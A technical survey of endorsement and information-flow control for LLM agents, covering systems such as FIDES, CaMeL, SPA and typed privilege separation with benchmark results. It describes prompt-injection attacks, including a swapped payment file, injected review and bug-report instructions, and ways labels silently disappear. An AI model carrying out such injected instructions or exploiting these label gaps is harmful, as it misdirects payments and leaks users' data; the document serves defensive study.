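# Endorsing untrusted model outputs in agent systems: methods and remaining attacks

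## What endorsement is and why agents need it

In computer security, endorsement means relabelling untrusted data as trusted. It is part of information-flow control, a technique in which every piece of data in a program carries a label that the system checks before the data reaches anything sensitive. The technique dates from the 1970s. In the last few years, researchers have applied it to AI agents, which are programs in which a large language model works out how to do a task and then does it by calling tools, such as a mailbox search or a bank transfer.

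An agent of this kind reads a lot of text written by strangers. That text reaches the model through the same channel as the user's instructions, and *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) lists the agent's inability to reliably tell the two apart as one cause of harm. Someone who plants an instruction in an email or a web page may therefore get the agent to carry it out, which is called prompt injection. Microsoft's developer post *Information-flow control* describes a case in which an attacker opened a public issue on GitHub, and a coding assistant that handled the issue copied data from a private repository into a public comment. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, object to scanning incoming text for signs of an attack, because every detector invites a new evasion and guarantees nothing. Information-flow control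 instead uses where the text came from, regardless of what it says.

A single example will serve throughout. A firm has a mail assistant that deals with email from its suppliers, and from each message the assistant needs three values:

- a **category tag**, such as "invoice", "delivery notice" or "query", which settles what the assistant does next;
- a **payee account number**, which goes into a payment;
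- a **free-text note**, meaning whatever the supplier wrote that fits no field (half the goods will come a week late, say), which the assistant has to read before it can rearrange anything.

All three come out of the email, and anyone can send the firm an email.

### Integrity labels

An integrity label is a mark on a piece of data that records whether an outsider could have influenced it. In the simplest scheme there are two labels, trusted and untrusted. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, write them **T** and **U** and order them **T** ⊑ **U**, which means that trusted data may go wherever untrusted data may go, but not the reverse. When a program computes something from several inputs, the result takes the join (⊔) of their labels:

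**T** ⊔ **T** = **T**  **T** ⊔ **U** = **U**  **U** ⊔ **U** = **U**

A result is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted. If the assistant adds nine figures from the firm's own ledger to one from a supplier's email, the total is untrusted. A finer scheme labels each item with the set of people who could have written to it. The label for combined data, called the join, is then the union of those sets, so combining data from {A, B, C} with data from {B, C, D} gives the label {A, B, C, D}.

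The same rule covers a language model's output, where it is more restrictive because nobody can trace exactly which words of a prompt shaped which words of the answer. Costa and colleagues therefore give the answer the join of the labels on everything the model received. For example, a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted, however sensible it reads.

The label does not show whether a value is true. The firm's own supplier register can be labelled trusted and still be out of date. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), an early treatment written for the US Air Force, lists supplying false data as a threat to a system, but its definition of integrity covers only whether the system behaves as its creator intended. For agents, *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) similarly bases trust on where a value came from and who authorised it.

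Data can also influence an action without entering it. Suppose the mail assistant's plan contains the line "if the tag is 'invoice', pay this month's standing amount to the account in our register". The amount and the account are both trusted. Yet an outsider's email decided whether the payment would happen. To catch this, a system keeps a program-counter label: the label of all the data that influenced which instruction is now running. It starts as trusted. When the program enters a branch whose condition used the tag, the program-counter label becomes untrusted, and every step inside the branch inherits it. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, a system that checks an agent's whole plan before any tool runs, compute the label of a step with inputs x₁ to xₙ as

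label(step) = pc ⊔ label(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ)

where pc is the program-counter label. The payment fails the check even though each of its arguments would pass.

This is hard to get right because a branch that the program skips can also carry information. For example, a variable "on hold" might start as true, with a branch that sets it to false if the email has the tag "invoice". When the email has some other tag, the assignment never runs, so a monitor that only watches the run never changes the variable's label. The variable is still labelled "trusted", even though its value depends on the email. In their survey *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) use the confidentiality version of this problem to argue for analysing programs before they run. Garby and colleagues found the same gap in CaMeL, an agent defence from Google DeepMind. Girrens and Wang avoid it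 by checking both branches in advance.

Many agents have no written plan to analyse. The model chooses each action after reading the result of the last, so each action depends on the model's whole context. Such systems keep one running label. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) uses a "current label" that summarises all the data observed so far, and Microsoft's experimental version for GitHub's command-line coding agent updates a context label after each tool result. With a single label, everything the assistant does after reading the first supplier email is untrusted. Sabelfeld and Myers call this "label creep" and describe it as the reason dynamic labelling had proved too restrictive for general use.

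### Noninterference, and why endorsement breaks it

What all this tracking buys is a guarantee called noninterference. Run a program twice with the same trusted inputs and different untrusted ones. If the trusted outputs come out the same, whatever the untrusted inputs were, then untrusted data does not interfere with trusted data. (Language models answer at random, so Garby and colleagues compare the probabilities of the outputs instead, and allow that untrusted data may affect whether a run finishes at all.)

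The guarantee has a counterpart for confidentiality, which is that secret inputs must not affect public outputs. As Sabelfeld and Myers describe it, confidentiality keeps information from flowing to the wrong destinations, and integrity keeps it from flowing in from the wrong sources. Most of the theory carries over when "secret" is replaced with "untrusted" and "public" with "trusted". The match is imperfect because a program can corrupt its own data by miscalculating, without any outsider, whereas a leak requires someone to receive the secret.

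Confidentiality and integrity rules both need exceptions. A password checker, for example, has to reveal whether a guess was right, which tells the guesser a little about the password. Relabelling secret data as public in this way is called declassification. Endorsement, its counterpart for integrity, relabels untrusted data as trusted. In *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017) call both operations "downgrading" and state that a system loses noninterference once it permits them.

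Any useful endorsement gives up noninterference. If the mail assistant endorses the category tag, two emails that differ only in what the supplier wrote can produce different trusted tags, which noninterference rules out. To keep the guarantee, the endorsement would have to yield the same trusted tag for every possible email, and then there would be no reason to read the email. The designer therefore has to specify who can still exert influence, over what, and how much. Endorsement need not weaken confidentiality as well, since Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing data in their programming language, LLMbda, leaves its guarantee about secrets intact.

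### The planner and the quarantined model

Willison's 2023 blog post *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* introduced the usual architecture for keeping labels low in an agent. The architecture uses two language models, with a controller made of ordinary software between them. The planner (Willison's "privileged" model) takes the user's request, chooses the actions and has access to the tools, but should see only trusted data. The quarantined model reads the untrusted content, has no tools and only returns values.

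An opaque variable is a stored value that the planner can pass on by name without reading it. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The planner tells the controller to fetch the email, and the controller stores the text under a name such as $VAR1 and gives the planner only the name. The planner then asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller substitutes the real text, sends it to the quarantined model and stores the reply as $VAR2. The planner then tells the controller to display $VAR2 to the user. The planner never reads the email or the summary.

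Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model does something verifiable, such as sorting text into a fixed set of categories, the controller may check that the answer is one of those categories and pass it to the planner. This step is an endorsement, though Willison does not call it that in the post.

The split protects the plan but does much less to protect the values that pass through it. Girrens and Wang describe a user who asks an agent to retrieve an invoice and, a day later, to pay it. The invoice contains an attacker's account number, so the money goes to the attacker even though the agent takes only the steps the user wanted. The attack doesn't need an injected instruction. CaMeL, published in 2025, was a response to a flaw in the dual-model pattern. Willison describes it as turning the user's command into steps in a Python-like language and checking the inputs and outputs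 of each step.

The second half of the defence is therefore a policy on tool calls. Costa and colleagues call a tool call consequential when it could do real harm, and permit it only if its own label and the labels of all its arguments are trusted. For the mail assistant, a payment is consequential. The payee account number came from an untrusted email, so the policy blocks the payment.

### What the policy costs

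That refusal is correct if the email is fraudulent, but it also happens when the email is genuine. Most of the emails are genuine, so the refusal usually stops the assistant from paying suppliers, which is what the firm bought it to do.

Several groups have measured the effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark with planted attacks and 97 user tasks in four simulated settings (office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack). The figures below are shares of tasks completed without attacks. The basic agent is a single model that reads everything. FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, hides untrusted data in variables.

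| System | Tasks | Policy off | Policy on | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | Costa and colleagues |
| Basic agent | Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | Costa and colleagues |
| Basic agent | Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | Costa and colleagues |
| Basic agent | Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | Costa and colleagues |
| FIDES | Banking | 65.0% | 52.5% | Costa and colleagues |
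| SPA | All four | 53.0% | 29.0% | Girrens and Wang |
| CaMeL (GPT-5.2) | Banking | 66.7% | 37.5% | Garby and colleagues |

Travel avoids the large losses seen elsewhere because many of its tools may run on untrusted data as long as no secret gets out. These systems also enforce rules about secrets, so integrity rules don't account for every lost task, but Girrens and Wang attribute most of their loss to them. With the policy on, the checker rejected about 53% of runs before they started, typically because a plan passed a tool's untrusted output to an action that required trusted data. Hiding data in variables reduces the loss for FIDES, but it also lowers the baseline from which that loss is measured.

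The benchmark probably understates the policy's value. In SPA, fixing the plan in advance had already cut successful attacks to four in 949 runs, so the policy could remove only those four, and it lowered the task completion rate by 24 percentage points. But the attack in that test mostly plants instructions, which an agent with a fixed plan ignores anyway. It seldom just supplies a false value, as the invoice fraudster does.

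Some of the blocked tasks have no safe version under the strict rule. Three of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read an untrusted file and act on its contents. Garby and colleagues let their agent endorse data in such cases, then removed that ability. Completed runs fell from 36 of 48 to 30 with one model, and from 31 to 26 with another. Samples this small leave wide margins of error, but the cause is clear enough because the policy forbids those actions without endorsement. Endorsement also let two attacks succeed in 1,296 attacked runs across three models. In both, the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request, which the agent endorsed and paid.

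### The available methods

Girrens and Wang conclude that future systems could recover lost tasks through "scoped endorsement", which raises a value's label only after an explicit check. Whatever the check is, the system's safety depends on it. For example, *APPA* (2026), a design for agents that use many tools, treats the language model as untrusted but counts its sanitizers, schema validators and label casts among the components that must be correct.

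Some values need no check, because the planner can pass them along unread to a tool that accepts untrusted data. For the rest, designers have these options:

- **Type restriction** lets the quarantined model return only a boolean, a number, an item from a fixed list or another checked type, as FIDES does by adding the type to the label.
- **Independent evidence** means comparing the value with something the sender could not alter, such as the account number in the firm's own supplier register.
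- **Sanitizing** strips or rewrites the parts of a text that could act as instructions, and then treats the remainder as trusted.
- **Classification** passes the text through a model trained to spot prompt injection and endorses whatever the model lets through.
- **User confirmation** shows a person the exact value and endorses that value, and nothing else, if the person approves.
- **Transparent endorsement**, a rule from Cecchetti and colleagues that can sit on top of any other method, allows endorsement only if whoever supplied the data could also read it.

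## Deciding which values to endorse

A designer should find out whether the agent needs to endorse a value before building a check for it. In many tasks it doesn't, because the planner would make the same tool calls whatever the value was.

### Tasks that need no endorsement

Costa and colleagues divide tasks on this basis. Let D be all the states that the user's mailbox, files and other data might be in. For each state d, let S(d) be the set of action sequences (tool calls and a final reply) that would complete the task. The task is data-independent if

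⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every d in D

which means that at least one sequence works in every state. All other tasks are data-dependent, and the planner has to learn something about the data before it can choose its calls.

Forwarding the top three emails to a colleague is data-independent, because the planner can pass them on as an opaque variable. Summarizing them first adds a call to the quarantined model, but the calls are still the same for any mailbox. Completing the tasks due today in a to-do list is data-dependent, because the calls needed depend on what the tasks are.

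Data-dependent tasks often need less endorsement than they seem to. Suppose the user wants a calendar event created if any of three emails contains a meeting request. In FIDES, the quarantined model first gives a yes-or-no answer, which the planner reads. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading it. Only the yes-or-no answer has to influence the plan, but anyone who controls that answer still controls which path the agent takes. Costa and colleagues classify about a fifth of AgentDojo's user tasks as data-dependent, with shares ranging from 5% in office work to 44% in banking.

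Opaque variables work best when a policy treats each argument of a tool separately. For a call that sends a message, FIDES can require the decision to send and the recipient to be trusted while allowing untrusted text in the body. An outsider can then influence the message's content but not who receives it. One of the emails could still instruct the quarantined model to return an empty summary, and the agent would send it. Requiring the body to be trusted as well would prevent the agent from doing the task. In the AgentDojo tests, FIDES's policies did not check tool arguments, so the absence of successful attacks is weak evidence of protection against false values.

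Labelling individual fields can help too. In one banking task, the agent must change the user's password if a recent transaction looks suspicious. FIDES labelled amounts and dates as trusted and hid the subject lines. The planner classified a large amount as suspicious and changed the password without endorsement. Costa and colleagues count this as a poor decision because the model never read the subject lines, but the policy correctly allowed it.

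Agents that operate a computer through screenshots, clicks and keystrokes are harder to protect, because a single screen mixes the application's own controls with text from strangers. Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CUA*, use the example of a shop owner who asks an agent to copy a customer's review into a product's Description field. The review includes an instruction to paste it into the Title field instead. Their system handles each action as follows:

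1. Software covers the review on the screen with a labelled placeholder.
2. The acting model sees only the masked screen and writes a short program for the next action. The program fixes which region to query, what type of answer to expect and how to use the answer.
3. An isolated model reads the review. The program receives a reference to the text, which works like an opaque variable.
4. Another model finds the Description field on the masked screen. Only then does the software replace the reference with the review and type it in.

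Choudhary and colleagues call this "bounded endorsement", because trusted data determines in advance which information the agent may take from untrusted content and how the agent may use it. Yes-or-no answers, numbers and items from a fixed list can affect more than text can, because the program can branch on them. The software also keeps the pasted review masked on later screens, because it would otherwise reappear inside the shop's own form, where the acting model could treat it as trusted content.

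Across 6,000 runs on 400 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, the system completed slightly fewer tasks than an ordinary agent that saw everything (53.55% against 55.12%) and took about three times as long. Free text made up 47.6% of the answers it requested, so passing text by reference was essential. However, these runs contained no attacks, and people wrote the masking rules by hand. If a rule misses a region with untrusted content, the acting model reads that content.

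### Writing an endorsement down

Some values will still have to steer the plan or fill an argument that must be trusted. For these, LLMbda, the programming language from Garby and colleagues, has an explicit instruction, `endorse`, which takes a target label and a value. Their example is close to the mail assistant's category tag:

1. The program opens a separate, empty conversation with the model and asks it to classify an email. The reply carries the label "untrusted".
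2. The program maps the reply to one of a few known tags.
3. It endorses the tag.
4. It sends an email with the tag as the subject line and "Acknowledged." as the body.

The email tool refuses any message whose subject or body is untrusted, so without step 3 the program would stop at step 4. It doesn't check the recipient, whereas the FIDES policy above checks the recipient but not the body. Which arguments to check depends on what the tool is for, so someone has to decide this for each tool.

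The label that `endorse` produces follows a precise rule. Write i for the integrity part of the target label, s for the confidentiality part of the value's own label, and pc for the program-counter label. Then

new label = pc ⊔ ⟨i, s⟩

A secret password stays secret after the program endorses it, because s comes from the value itself. Because of pc, endorsing something inside a branch that depends on untrusted data has no effect. To endorse only tags on an approved list, Garby and colleagues therefore endorse a copy first, test the copy, and release it only if it is on the list. Otherwise the program returns the original, which is still untrusted. A programmer could easily make the mistake of testing the tag first and endorsing it inside the branch, where the endorsement has no effect because the test reads untrusted data.

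Their "insulated" theorem makes the point about secrets exact. Consider an observer who can see all public data, whether trusted or untrusted, and compare two runs that differ only in their secrets. Each run produces a distribution, μ or ν, over what the observer might see. The probabilities may sum to less than one, because a run might never finish, and div is the missing probability. The theorem guarantees that some third distribution, with a total of at most one, is at least as large as both μ and ν at every point. The distance Δ between the two therefore has a limit:

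Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2

If both runs always finish, the distributions are identical and the observer learns nothing about the secrets. This holds whatever an attacker writes in the untrusted data and however often the program endorses it. The theorem does not protect integrity in the same way, since a program that endorses every account number it reads still satisfies it.

One accidental endorsement can also lead to more. If an agent mistakenly endorses an attacker's text and then generates code from it, that code can use `endorse` without restriction. Garby and colleagues suggest a variant of `endorse` that permanently marks every endorsed value and refuses to endorse a marked value again. Their proposal also bars generated code from using the unrestricted instruction. They do not prove what this achieves for integrity, but the mark lets a policy distinguish data that was trusted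 from the start from data that was endorsed later.

Randori, an agent used to test the language, has a planner that writes the `endorse` instructions itself. The planner first practises on invented data, where every file contains the same placeholder, and then writes the final program before opening any real file. An attacker's file therefore cannot influence where the endorsements go, but it can supply the values being endorsed.

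Attacks on the Randori agent succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks, which makes endorsement look safer than it is. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a task with an attack, the attack needed a tool call or file read that the agent's plan would never contain, so it failed whatever the agent endorsed. The other 47 pairings account for 423 runs. Both successes came from one of these, the swapped payment file described earlier, where the attack worked in two of three attempts with GPT-5.2. No type restriction applied because the agent was endorsing open-ended account numbers and amounts. Garby and colleagues argue that the user authorised this by asking the agent to follow the file, which describes the request fairly but doesn't help a user whose file has changed.

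Without attacks, Randori completed 75% of the tasks with GPT-5.2, twice the rate of CaMeL with policies on. It also completed slightly more than CaMeL with policies off, but 16 tasks are too few to tell whether that difference is real. Randori's tools had somewhat looser policies than CaMeL's, so endorsement may not explain all of the doubling.

### Endorsement that nobody wrote

If an untrusted value carries a trusted label when it reaches a tool, the system has endorsed it, even if the code has no `endorse` instruction. Garby and colleagues found several ways this can happen in CaMeL, including a skipped branch that leaves a variable's trusted label in place. LLMbda guards its conversation history against the same problem by stopping the run whenever code in an untrusted branch tries to add to a trusted conversation. Relabelling the conversation as untrusted at that point would not be enough,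 because the label would stay trusted in any run that skipped the branch.

Another gap lies outside the tracked program. CaMeL checks labels inside an interpreter, but the ordinary Python code around it calls the planner for a new program when one fails. Each new program starts with clean labels, even though the error message that helped shape it may contain untrusted data. CaMeL censors these messages, but there is no formal guarantee that this is enough. The retry loop can also leak secrets, since whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and enough attempts can reveal all of it.

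Ordinary operations can lose a label too. In CaMeL, inserting an untrusted value into a string literal made the value trusted, so a payment reference built from a template and a supplier's text would have passed the check. The same problem arose with screen coordinates when Choudhary and colleagues attacked a version of CaMeL that operates graphical interfaces and had been asked to upvote a post. The program was correct, but the model that located the button, whose input included the attacker's content, returned the position of another post's downvote button. The attack worked in four of five runs without altering the program or the branch it took.

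Some designs drop labels on purpose. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, propose ignoring the labels of inputs that made little difference to an answer. Suppose the mail assistant answers a question about stock levels with both the firm's ledger and a supplier's email in its context. Call the answer y, the full context C and the trusted part of it C′. The method accepts the trusted label if

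U(y | C) − U(y | C′) ≤ λ

where U measures how well the model predicts y from a given context (technically, its negative perplexity) and λ is a tolerance that the designer sets.

On its own, this test would be a silent endorsement. It averages over the whole answer, so a long reply might stay within the tolerance even if the email had changed one digit. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore run the model again on the trusted documents alone and return the new answer, whose text does not depend on the email. Any implementation of the method needs this second run. Because the email helped to shape y, an attacker may still be able to make the test fail and keep the answer untrusted, but this is much less serious than a false value.

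In the agent experiments, the method gave a more permissive label than the baseline in more than 85% of cases. The baseline asked the model to predict the label. The method helps only when the agent didn't need the untrusted input, so an account number that appears only in a supplier's email will stay untrusted.

### Strict labels and missing labels

SPA, the plan-checking system from Girrens and Wang, avoids most of these gaps by never endorsing untrusted values. Its quarantined model can never raise a value's integrity, so even a yes-or-no answer about an untrusted email is untrusted. The planner runs once per request and gets no feedback when the checker rejects its plan, so an attacker has no retry loop to exploit. Stored results keep their labels, so an account number from Monday's invoice is still untrusted on Tuesday.

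The planner sees only descriptions of stored results, not their contents. SPA gives any value written directly into a plan the same label as the user's request, so a stored account number would become trusted if the planner could read it and copy it into the plan.

An auditor of SPA has little to inspect beyond the labels and limits that the deployer set for each tool. But as described earlier, the label checks greatly reduce task completion, from 62.5% to 35.3% on a version of AgentDojo that spreads each task over several requests.

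SPA also needs someone to label every tool. *APPA* is a design for organisations that have not done this yet. It marks the output of an unlabelled tool "Unknown", without guessing whether it is trusted, and lets the agent carry on. The agent's running label then consists of the combined label of all data whose status is known and a list of the unresolved sources. When the agent reaches a check, such as for a payment, that depends on one of those sources, the system looks for a "cast", a function that the deployer registered in advance to assign the source a label no higher than a fixed ceiling. If no cast applies, the call fails.

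A cast cannot raise the part of a label that is already known, so it cannot make data trusted once the system has marked it untrusted. But it can assign the wrong label to an unknown source. *APPA* proves that casts never turn untrusted data into trusted data, assuming each cast is at least as strict as the correct label. If a cast marks a web-search tool as trusted, the system endorses everything that tool returns. Casts therefore need the same scrutiny as explicit endorsements.

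For data known to be untrusted, the design has a narrower exception that lets a person, a fixed rule or another model approve one call with its exact arguments, without changing any labels. The mail assistant would need a new approval to pay the same account again next month. This suits payments better than endorsing the account number, which would leave the number trusted for any later use.

*APPA* reports no successful attacks in 1,320 test episodes, with completion rates between 64.2% and 91%. One of its two benchmarks is its own, and it omits AgentDojo, so these rates are not comparable with SPA's. Removing the system's suggestions for getting past a blocked call lowered completion on its own benchmark from 88% to 35% with one model, while attacks still failed. Much of the drop in completion under strict labels may therefore come from agents that give up when a check fails.

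### Listing a design's endorsement points

These cases suggest a procedure for finding every endorsement in a design, including the accidental ones:

1. List each consequential tool call and all its arguments. Mark the arguments that the policy leaves unchecked, since each of those is a decision to accept anything.
2. Trace every checked argument back to its sources, and cross out those that depend only on trusted data.
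3. List the branches, loops and retries that depend on untrusted data. Include code that runs outside the label tracking.
4. Look for places where a label could disappear, such as string templates, stored results, error messages, screen coordinates and tools that nobody has labelled.
5. For each value that remains, see whether the planner could pass it on unread to an argument that accepts untrusted data.
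6. Write an explicit endorsement for the rest. Record who can write to the source, which argument or branch the value may affect, and what check must come first.
7. Remove the endorsements one at a time and rerun the user's tasks. If nothing breaks, leave that endorsement out.

For the mail assistant, the list comes out like this:

| Value from the supplier's email | Where it goes | Endorsement needed? |
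|---|---|---|
| Category tag | A branch in the assistant's plan | Yes, because the plan depends on it |
| Payee account number | The account field of a payment | Yes, unless the number comes from somewhere else |
| Free-text note, forwarded to the warehouse | The body of a message | No, if the policy accepts untrusted text there |
| Free-text note, used to rearrange a delivery | The planner's choice of actions | Yes, for whatever part of it the planner has to read |

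## Restricting the quarantined model's answer to a fixed type

Restricting the quarantined model's answer to one of eight category names makes it safer for the mail assistant to endorse its category tag. A supplier's email can still affect which name the model returns, but it cannot pass arbitrary text to the planner.

### From schema to trusted value

The process has four steps:

1. The planner writes a schema, which is a machine-readable description of the answers it will accept. For the tag, this is a list of eight strings.
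2. The quarantined model receives the email and a question, such as which category the email belongs to.
3. Software makes sure that the answer fits the schema.
4. A policy decides whether an answer of this type may influence a consequential action.

The planner has to write the schema while its context is still trusted. If it had already read the email, the attacker could have influenced the list of categories, and one of the eight might be an instruction. Some systems avoid this by having a developer define the schema in advance.

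Constrained decoding enforces the schema as the model writes. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Constrained decoding rules out the tokens that could not lead to a valid answer, and the model chooses among the rest. If the schema permits only "invoice", "delivery notice" and "query", the first token has to begin one of those three. An injected instruction may make the wrong category more likely, but it cannot make the model output anything outside the three. Costa and colleagues point out that the software that runs language models already uses this technique to produce tool calls. Model providers usually call it "structured outputs".

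The alternative to constrained decoding is to let the model write freely and then use a parser, ordinary code that extracts the answer and rejects anything that doesn't fit the type. This lets the model reason before it answers, but the reasoning is untrusted free text, so the software must discard it. Error messages must not quote the rejected answer for the same reason. Constrained decoding produces a permitted answer even when none is right, so the list of categories needs an option such as "other".

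A schema restricts very little if one of its fields is a string. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a defence for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, in which one agent reads untrusted content and passes a JSON summary to a second agent that has the tools. In tests, 63.7% of the injections leaked into the summaries. No attack succeeded, so the second agent evidently didn't act on what leaked, but the defence would weaken if attackers found wording that agent did act on.

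### Types as part of the label

FIDES, the system from Costa and colleagues, orders the types in its labels by capacity, meaning how many bits a permitted answer can carry:

bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string

A boolean carries one bit, a choice from three options carries about 1.6, and a string has no fixed limit. A full label is a pair (ℓ, μ), where ℓ is the security label and μ is the type. The system combines the two parts separately:

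(ℓ₁, μ₁) ⊔ (ℓ₂, μ₂) = (ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂, μ₁ ⊔ μ₂)

Leaving confidentiality aside, a yes-or-no answer about a supplier's email gets the label (**U**, bool), and a summary of the same email gets (**U**, string). A policy can then let an action depend on the boolean but not on the string. The boolean is still labelled untrusted, and the policy endorses it by accepting it anyway. An auditor therefore has to read the policy for every tool, because there may be no relabelling instruction to search for.

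Costa and colleagues justify the exception by arguing that a boolean alone is unlikely to lead to a prompt injection. They also suggest letting the quarantined model choose from a list of tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email. SPA, the plan checker described earlier, allows neither.

Combining these labels does not add their capacities. The join of bool with bool is still bool, so a planner that has read twenty yes-or-no answers has the same label as one that has read a single answer, even though it may have received twenty bits. A policy meant to limit total influence also needs a counter.

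Trusted text also has to be labelled with the lowest type, whatever its actual format. If the user's request were labelled (**T**, string), combining it with (**U**, bool) would give (**U**, string), and the policy would block every consequential action after the first typed answer. Costa and colleagues give the user's request the lowest label by default, which avoids this problem as long as that label includes the lowest type.

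The FIDES evaluation on AgentDojo did not test typed answers, because the researchers left out constrained decoding, which they found unnecessary for most of the tasks. The completion rates given earlier therefore reflect hidden variables and untyped queries, and don't show how well typed endorsement works.

The version of FIDES that Microsoft released doesn't restrict the quarantined model's answer to a fixed type. It has been part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents, since May 2026. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the feature is experimental, and its labels cover only integrity and confidentiality. The function that queries the quarantined model takes a prompt and a list of variables but no schema, and Microsoft's documentation specifies that the result is always untrusted. A one-word category tag therefore gets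 the same integrity label as a page of text. Once the main model has read the tag, any tool that doesn't accept untrusted context is blocked, or needs the user's approval if the developer has chosen that setting.

A developer could add typed endorsement by hand. In Agent Framework, a tool can declare the integrity of its own output, which overrides the label the framework would otherwise compute from the inputs. A custom tool could therefore classify the email, check the answer against the list and declare the result trusted. Microsoft recommends such declarations for tools that fetch data. The framework does not check whether they are justified, so safety would depend entirely on the developer's code.

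Microsoft's researchers list constrained decoding as a direction they want to pursue. Version 1.26.0 of the Python package was released on November 13. Its release notes, collected in Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026), list several changes to how FIDES handles replayed conversations and approvals, but don't mention typed labels.

### Type-directed privilege separation

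The first detailed test of typed answers came from Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. Their method lets the quarantined model send the privileged agent four types of value:

| Type | Why they permit it |
|---|---|
| Integer | An instruction needs some free text, and a number contains none |
| Floating-point number | It covers more values than an integer but is still only a number |
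| Boolean | It is equivalent to the integers 0 and 1 |
| Choice from a fixed list | The developer has checked every string on the list in advance |

The quarantined model can return several values together, in what Jacob and colleagues call a handoff. They limit the length of arrays because a long list of numbers could encode text. A single integer with no upper limit can also encode a message of any length, so giving every number a range is sensible, although their definition of the integer type doesn't require one.

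They built three agents, each with and without the defence. Utility in the table is the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Agent | Model | Utility, undefended | Utility, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

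The shopping agent searches WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products, for an item that matches the user's request. Product pages include reviews, which anyone could have written. The quarantined model reads each review and returns two integers from 0 to 10, rating how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. The privileged agent sees only the number of reviews and the median of each score. In the attack, one review contained a fake alert that the product was a banned substance and an instruction for the agent to leave the page.

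The shopping result is good evidence that the attack fails, but weak evidence that two integers can adequately replace a review. WebShop has no reviews, so Jacob and colleagues generated them with GPT-4o. The benchmark scores a purchase on how well it matches the attributes and price the user asked for, so an agent that ignored the reviews could probably have scored as well.

The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email. The quarantined model reads the other person's messages and returns their suggested times as a list of one-hour slots from a fixed set. It also stores a description of the meeting in an opaque variable. The privileged agent compares the suggested times with the user's calendar, then either proposes new ones or books the meeting. In the attack, the other person asked for the user's whole calendar for the week, and the undefended agent leaked private details in 63 of 100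 email threads. Types suit this task well because it mostly requires finding when someone is free, which a list of slots can fully express.

Fixing bugs is harder to reduce to types. Anyone can submit a bug report to a public code repository, so the report is untrusted, but the agent needs to know what it contains. The defended version works like this:

1. A quarantined agent reads the report, explores a copy of the code and returns a handoff. This contains one of 52 bug categories, one of three sizes of fix and a list of suspicious code regions. Each region has a file index, one of eight roles (such as "suspected to contain the bug"), a start line and an end line.
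2. Software replaces each file index with the matching path from the repository's own file list.
3. A planning agent sees only the handoff and a clean copy of the code, and writes three possible plans for the fix in ordinary language.
4. A judge model that has access to the bug report compares the plans in pairs and returns only the number of the best one.
5. The privileged agent receives the handoff and the chosen plan, and fixes the bug in a clean copy of the code.

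Because the judge returns only a number, the privileged agent gets a free-text plan that the attacker cannot write any part of. The design departs from the usual pattern by letting its quarantined agent run shell commands. An injected instruction could take over that agent, so the defence depends on isolating its commands in a container and giving the later agents clean copies.

The attack added a request to the end of each bug report, asking the agent to create an unrelated file. It almost always worked on the undefended agent. The defence stopped it completely, but the number of bugs fixed fell from 123 of 180 to 81. Jacob and colleagues attribute the fall to the benchmark, which uses real bug reports whose plain-language explanations are often essential to the repair. The handoff covers where the bug probably is and what kind it is, but has no field for what the program should do instead.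 Suppose a report explains that a function crashes when it finds nothing and should return an empty list instead. The handoff can express little more than "uncaught exception" and some line numbers, so the planning agent has to guess the intended behaviour.

Designing the handoff also took considerable testing on a separate set of bugs, and a different task would need a new handoff. All three agents were tested only against injected instructions. Jacob and colleagues treat false but well-typed information as a separate problem that their method does not prevent. The next section covers this problem.

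*Twin Agent* (2026) offers a looser restriction for tasks like these. One agent explores the untrusted material and sends compact hints to another agent, which acts on them. An adjustable "hint budget" controls the trade-off between security and utility. In tests that included coding tasks with injected attacks, the design kept much of the original agent's utility and substantially reduced attack success. But it has no formal guarantee, and even a text as short as "run setup.sh" can hold an instruction.

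### Typed questions chosen at run time

A fixed handoff requires the developer to predict what the agent will need to know. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the agent choose its questions as it works. Like the Secure-CUA system described earlier, theirs replaces the untrusted parts of a web page with labelled placeholders.

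To learn something about a hidden review, the agent identifies the review's placeholder, asks a question in ordinary language and specifies the type of answer. The type can be a boolean, an integer, a floating-point number, a date or a choice from a list. Numbers need a minimum and a maximum. The quarantined model reads only that review, writes a few sentences of reasoning and then gives its answer. A parser discards the reasoning and returns the answer to the agent if it fits the type.

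An agent that asks too many questions could defeat its own protection, for example by reconstructing a hidden name one letter at a time. The agent's instructions forbid this. The software also allows at most five questions about each element per task, and at most ten options in a list.

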